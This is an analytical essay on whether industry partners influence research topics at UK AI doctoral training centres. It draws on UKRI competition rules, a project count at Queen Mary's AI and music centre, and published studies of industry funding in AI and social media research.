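Critics of industry funding worry that companies use it to steer what universities study. Applied to a doctoral centre, the worry combines three claims that need separate evidence:

- Partners' support depends on the topic.
- Students therefore work on different topics from those that they and their supervisors would otherwise have chosen.
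- The difference harms public research, for example because students avoid work that might embarrass a funder.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. A company might pay only for research on speech recognition, but give the money to a student who already planned to work on it. Another student might change topic to suit a sponsor and do better research as a result.

Some centres' published terms are enough to show that support depends on the topic. For example, Sheffield's top sponsorship tier pays for a project that the company proposes. Centres outside AI can go further. CDT CSM's *Project Proposal Call 2026 27 Cohort 8* (2026), from a centre in compound semiconductors, requires industry funding for over 70 per cent of projects. The centre highlights those projects in its catalogue and gives them priority when it allocates students, though it may balance this against students'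 preferences. UKRI set no such quota for the AI centres. Sound Futures, a centre at the University of Salford, sets milder terms in *Studentship funding*, asking sponsors to help identify a project that benefits them but has enough academic depth for a doctorate.

### Where partners can act

Partners can influence doctoral research long before anyone proposes a project. In 2023 UKRI asked for letters from partners involved in the "co-creation and co-design" of a centre, and its first example of a useful contribution was helping to shape the centre's vision or training. A partner that does this can affect some 50 doctorates. Each student may then choose a project freely, but within a field that the partner helped to define. Partners that joined after the outline stage had less room to shape the centre, because UKRI did not let applicants go beyond the scope described in their outline.

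In the 2018 competition, partners backing many bids also had a say in which ones succeeded. EPSRC told applicants that it would invite these partners to sort their bids into up to three tiers. A partner could put all its bids in one tier if it considered them equal. The interview panel would learn which tier a bid was in, but UKRI would not tell the applicants.

EPSRC did this, sensibly, so that panels would not have to guess a company's priorities from the size of its cash offers or rely on claims about those priorities that they could not check. It also said that panels would consider all the evidence about partners together, and that a bid would neither gain nor lose by having no tier. But UKRI funded 16 of the 37 AI bids it invited to the final stage, so a low tier from an important partner could have lost a bid its funding, and applicants had no chance to respond to it. UKRI does not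 appear to have published the tiers, so outsiders cannot tell whether they changed any result. Its published criteria for 2023 do not include such a ranking.

Once a centre opens, partners can propose projects, help supervise them and sit on advisory boards. A project proposal affects one student, but advice given through a board can affect every later cohort.

UKRI included some protection in the 2023 round. Each centre had to have a source of advice independent of its universities and partners, and panels assessed the plans for it. However, UKRI did not say that these advisers must approve projects or see sponsorship agreements, so they might never learn that a sponsor had changed a topic. UKRI also told centres to make students' data openly available wherever possible, which would make it harder for a partner to hide an unwelcome result.

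UKRI promised to judge partners' engagement by its added value rather than its monetary value, which protects bids whose partners have little cash. The promise offers less protection after the award, when a centre that is short of studentships may accept a topic because a company will pay for it. For the first round, EPSRC planned to review each centre once its third cohort had started, and required centres to invite a UKRI representative to an advisory board meeting at least once a year. That representative could at least ask how the centre chose its projects.

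### A count at Queen Mary

Queen Mary's first-round centre in AI and music, the AIM CDT, publishes a list of its students and their project titles. Some entries name an organisation the student is collaborating with. The table shows how many entries named a company in August 2026.

| Cohort's first year | Students listed | Projects naming a company | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 12 | 5 | 42% |
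| 2020 | 15 | 2 | 13% |
| 2021 | 17 | 4 | 24% |
| 2022 | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| 2023 | 18 | 6 | 33% |
| 2024 and 2025 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| All | 82 | 25 | 30% |

Apple and the music software company Steinberg each appear three times on AIM CDT's list, and Spotify and Universal Music Group each appear twice. Counting the BBC, a public body, would add one project in the 2020 cohort. The share rises and falls without a clear trend, and the cohorts are so small that two or three projects can change it substantially.

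The count misses some companies. The Centre for Digital Music's *Research Projects*, which covers the wider research group at Queen Mary, records £172,101 from Yamaha and £33,218 from the company STEM.TECH for two projects whose entries on the student list name no partner. Another £60,000 from Yamaha, for research on jazz piano, probably supports a third project. Including all three raises the total to 28 of 82, or 34 per cent. Companies can also take part without funding a studentship. Huan Zhang's entry names no partner, but AIM CDT lists two researchers at a Sony laboratory as collaborators on her automated coach for musicians.

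A reader also cannot tell from a company's name how much it contributed. The Centre for Digital Music gives sums for only nine of the 25 projects, ranging from £27,000 from the equipment maker Music Tribe to £181,004 from Steinberg. Apple, for example, may have paid for whole studentships or only shared data.

The most serious gap is that it is unclear whether a company set the topic or read a student's proposal and asked to join. Companies can also become interested after a project has begun, as when three start-ups approached Zhang about her system.

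The titles allow a rough comparison of topics within a cohort. In 2019 one student began "Polyphonic Music Transcription using Deep Learning" with Apple, while another began "Automatic music transcription with end-to-end deep neural networks" with no named partner. In 2023 one student's project on fast music generation was listed with Sony, and a classmate with no named company was also trying to speed up music generation. In these two cases, the students without a named company chose much the same subject as those with one.

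Other topics seem to attract no companies. None appears beside the projects on music and the brain or on using sound to support people with chronic pain. Companies do appear beside projects on mixing tools and music recommendation, which are closer to what they sell. This pattern would arise if companies steered students towards products, but also if students chose freely and companies then backed the projects they found useful.

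The student list is even less useful for detecting self-censorship. The student Luca Marinelli collected ratings of 606 television adverts for toys and found that those aimed at boys had louder and more distorted music. AIM CDT presents the results as evidence for regulators who want to act against gender stereotypes. Marinelli was free to criticise an industry, but no toy maker or advertiser appears as a partner on the list. A thesis critical of Spotify or Universal, by a student whom that company supported, would be a better test.

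A centre could answer many of these questions from its own files. An assessor should ask for the first written version of each project, its author, the date when the company became involved, and any later changes to the topic. The assessor should also ask which company proposals no student chose, because students have a real choice if they often turn companies down. Finally, the assessor should ask how often sponsors delayed a paper or restricted access to a thesis, both of which the University of Bath's *Sponsor Conditions* allow.

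### Research on industry influence

The following studies can suggest what to look for in the 28 AI centres, but none of them examines those centres, so their percentages do not apply there.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. They searched for public evidence that 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had received research money or awards from any of 14 large technology companies. Of the 149 professors they could classify, 77 (52 per cent) had received such support. They could not classify the other 118, so the share among all 267 could be anywhere from 29 to 73 per cent. Of the 33 professors they could classify who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 had received support.

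Abdalla and Abdalla argued that academics adapt their plans to suit likely funders, even if the companies do not intend it. But they measured who had received money, not whether anyone's research had changed. They also warned against generalising from four elite universities.

MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* summarises a 2023 *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, which argues that industry increasingly dominates the computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers that modern AI needs. In North America, companies hired almost 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. If the article is right, a company can influence a doctorate without funding it, because students choose topics that they have the data and machines to study. This is plausible for the UKRI centres, which could not spend their grants on expensive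 servers.

More recently, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify who had funded the research, then compared the fields the papers cited. Companies had funded 10 per cent of the papers from 2018 to 2022, and public or non-profit bodies 51 per cent. The company-funded papers cited a slightly narrower range of fields. The ten fields they cited most received 77 per cent of their citations, compared with 75 per cent for papers with other funding and 72 per cent for those with none.

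A gap of two percentage points between company and other funding is weak evidence that company money narrows research. Company-funded papers also tended to cite one another, but papers within each of the other two groups did so even more. But acknowledgements are an incomplete record, since authors sometimes leave out funders and may not mention free access to models or computers.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference between topics. It examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. A paper counted as tied to industry if at least one author had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from one of them, or collaborated with their staff. By this broad definition, 49 per cent of the papers had a tie. Ties were unusually common in research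 on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms.

This would be expected if companies directed attention towards their users and away from their products. But companies may have supported researchers who were already studying users, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not prove that companies had redirected research. They also compared public funding records with journal editors' CVs and found that the records captured only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Lists like Queen Mary's may have similar gaps.

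The closest evidence on British doctorates is older and does not concern AI. Lee and Miozzo (2014), in *How does working on university–industry collaborative projects affect science and engineering doctorates*, surveyed people with doctorates in physical sciences and engineering from one UK research university. Projects with industrial involvement led to fewer journal papers. There was also some evidence that these projects more often aimed to solve a particular firm's technical problem or build a prototype for it, and less often explored risky ideas or added to general knowledge.

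These results support the claim that industry involvement is associated with different research topics, but they do not necessarily show that it causes the difference, since students who want to work in industry may seek out such projects. The sample was also small, and Lee and Miozzo urged caution. The evidence on harm is mixed. Publishing fewer papers may hold back a student who wants an academic career, but an earlier study that Lee and Miozzo cite, based on interviews with 25 doctoral students on industrial projects, found no evidence of publication delays or trouble over intellectual property.

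Lee and Miozzo also explain that doctoral students deserve separate attention because they usually have only one project, while a professor can balance a company's project with several others. A sponsor's narrow problem may therefore take up all of a student's research.

### What defenders of partnerships can say

Partners are supposed to influence the centres. UKRI's aims for the 2023 round included meeting employers' skills needs by designing the training with industry and other users. The policy is much older. Lee and Miozzo describe a 1993 White Paper that called for closer links between public science and industry, and a government framework for 2004 to 2014 under which research was to be "strongly influenced by and delivered in partnership with end users". A critic who objects only that students work on companies' problems is therefore objecting to the scheme itself. UKRI's aims do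 not excuse a centre whose students avoid criticising a sponsor, since nothing in them requires that.

Many partners are public bodies or charities, such as the NHS and the Church of England, so the comparison with tobacco companies fits them less well. They can still have interests to protect, because a hospital may dislike research that finds fault with its care as much as a company dislikes criticism of its product.

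Partners also bring data that students could not otherwise obtain. Zhang, for example, is working with an examination board, the Associated Board of the Royal Schools of Music, to test her system on real students' performances. Simon Dixon, who directs the AIM CDT, said in Queen Mary University of London's *AI in music* that industry partnerships give research more real-world impact. He has an interest in saying so, but a system that gives feedback on exam performances does benefit from recordings of exams.

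Experience with companies is also useful to most students after they graduate. *UK Doctoral Graduates' Contribution to Innovation* (Chen, Lawson and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 70 per cent of people with UK doctorates take jobs outside academia. Lee and Miozzo found that industrial projects helped graduates' careers in the private sector, and found weak evidence that they harmed careers in universities and public research. A student who is sure they want an academic post may reasonably prefer a project without a sponsor.

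### Government as a rival explanation

Government may have steered topics more than companies did. For the 2023 round, UKRI set seven priority areas: science and research, health, environment and energy, agriculture and food, defence and security, creative industries, and responsible AI. Every centre had to fit at least one. UKRI sent proposals on the mathematical and computational foundations of AI to EPSRC's separate competition if they had no clear application. It also considered the balance between priority areas when choosing winners, so a strong bid could lose to a weaker one in a less crowded area.

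Queen Mary also received much more public money than company money. The Centre for Digital Music puts the UKRI grant at £6.2m. Its page lists company payments of about £1.1m for 11 projects that match the student list, excluding the uncertain one for jazz piano. All 82 students work on music or sound because UKRI funded a centre in that field, though Queen Mary's academics had proposed it. Companies were known to be involved in about a third of the projects.

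The two kinds of influence are hard to separate completely, because the Treasury's expectation of leverage also pushes universities towards partnerships. When a centre accepts a company's topic to fill a studentship, both government and the company have influenced that decision.

Comparing sponsored and unsponsored students in the same cohort at a single centre avoids some of this difficulty. They work under the same government priorities, so those priorities cannot explain a difference between their topics. Differences between supervisors still could explain it, if those with industrial contacts already preferred applied problems. An assessor should compare students who share a supervisor where possible, and start from the topics they proposed before any company was involved.
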